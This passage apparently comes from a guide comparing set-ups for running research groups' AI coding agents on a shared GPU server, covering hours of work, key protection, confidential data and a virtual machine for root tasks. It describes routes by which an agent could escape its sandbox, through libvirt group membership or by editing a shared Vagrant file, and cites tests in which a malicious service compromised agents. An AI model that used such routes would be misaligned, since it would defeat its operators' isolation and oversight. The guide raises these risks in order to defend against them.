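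Very little published evidence exists to check these hours against. Paul, the developer with the separate account for Claude, likes not having to deal with virtual machines. Another developer, writing on domenic.me, reached a set-up like D after "months of tinkering", though he also wanted it to work from his laptop and phone.

C takes 35 hours more than A in the first year. If the server's contents disappear and all four people lose two working days, the group loses 64 hours. On time alone, C is worth it if it prevents one such loss roughly every two years.

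C is the best choice for these four people, though B comes close if the group has protected its measurements. C takes 16 more hours a year than B, about what Ana would lose if she spent two days recovering her home directory. The better reason to choose C is to protect her keys, which give access to another institution's computers. A backup can restore her files, but it can't undo what somebody does with that access.

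### When the choice changes

If Ana had the server to herself, D would look much better. Her agents could share one virtual machine, which is far less work than maintaining three. The developer on domenic.me runs his agents this way, with sudo and without approval prompts, each in its own worktree. He has them start test servers through a program that gives each one its own port.

He also logged the virtual machine in to GitHub as himself, and accepts that an agent could delete his repositories. The worst he reports is that GPT-5.6 Sol merged a change to `main` when he had expected to review it first, an understandable mistake because he had asked it to get the change merged. He pushes his work often in case the machine is lost. Ana could do all of this, but with a narrower token instead of the full GitHub login.

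D is also the right choice for visitors whom the group doesn't trust, with a separate machine for each visitor, because A, B and C all depend on one kernel. Paul worries about kernel flaws even with only his own agent on the machine, and now installs updates by hand more often. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents generally, and regularly replacing their sandboxes so that code and secrets don't build up. Visitors also shouldn't be able to change services that the group's agents rely on. In tests described in *CARI* (2026), one malicious service compromised between eight and ten of ten developers' agents on average, depending on the model.

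If there are no GPUs to divide, D falls to about 16 hours of set-up and four hours a month, or 64 hours in the first year. That is only 16 hours more than C, and D lets the agents install their own packages at night. A group that often needs unusual software might well prefer D.

Confidential measurements are a problem in all four arrangements, because whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider. MIT CSAIL treats every prompt to a hosted model as a disclosure. MIT allows any service for low-risk data but only its own platform, Parley, for medium-risk data. High-risk data must never go to any model, and shouldn't be on CSAIL's research systems at all. So the group has to decide what the agents may read before it decides where they run. If the agents may not read anything confidential, they can still write the analysis and test it on made-up measurements in the same format, and a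 person can run it on the real ones. Arrangement C is enough for that, as long as the agents' accounts can't read `/data/assay`.

### Accounts for daily work and a virtual machine for root

The group can keep C and add one virtual machine, without a GPU, for work that needs root. Suppose Carla's agent can't build the project because of the missing HDF5 library.

1. The agent logs in to the virtual machine over SSH, where it has sudo, and fetches the code.
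2. It installs packages until the build works, then writes down the ones that mattered.
3. Daniel reads the list and installs them on the server. If they would conflict with Ben's software, he makes a container image that `carla-ai` can run without root.
4. The agent runs its training on the server's GPUs as `carla-ai`.
5. Daniel's nightly script replaces the virtual machine with a fresh copy.

The agent can do the first two steps at 2 a.m., and Daniel has a tested list to read in the morning. If two agents need root on the same night, each should have its own copy.

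Daniel should keep control of the virtual machines himself. On many systems, members of the `libvirt` group can create and start them without a password. An agent in that group could create a virtual machine with the server's whole disk attached, which would effectively give it root access to the server.

Files that come back from the virtual machine need some care too. Paul gives the example of Vagrant, which creates virtual machines from a configuration file. By default, Vagrant shares the folder containing this file with the machine, so an agent inside could change the file and wait for somebody to run Vagrant on the host. Here, Daniel only needs a short list of package names from the agent, which he can read carefully before he installs anything.

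The virtual machine might add eight hours of set-up and an hour a month to C, bringing the first-year total to about 68 hours. That is 28 hours fewer than D, and people and agents can still share all four GPUs.
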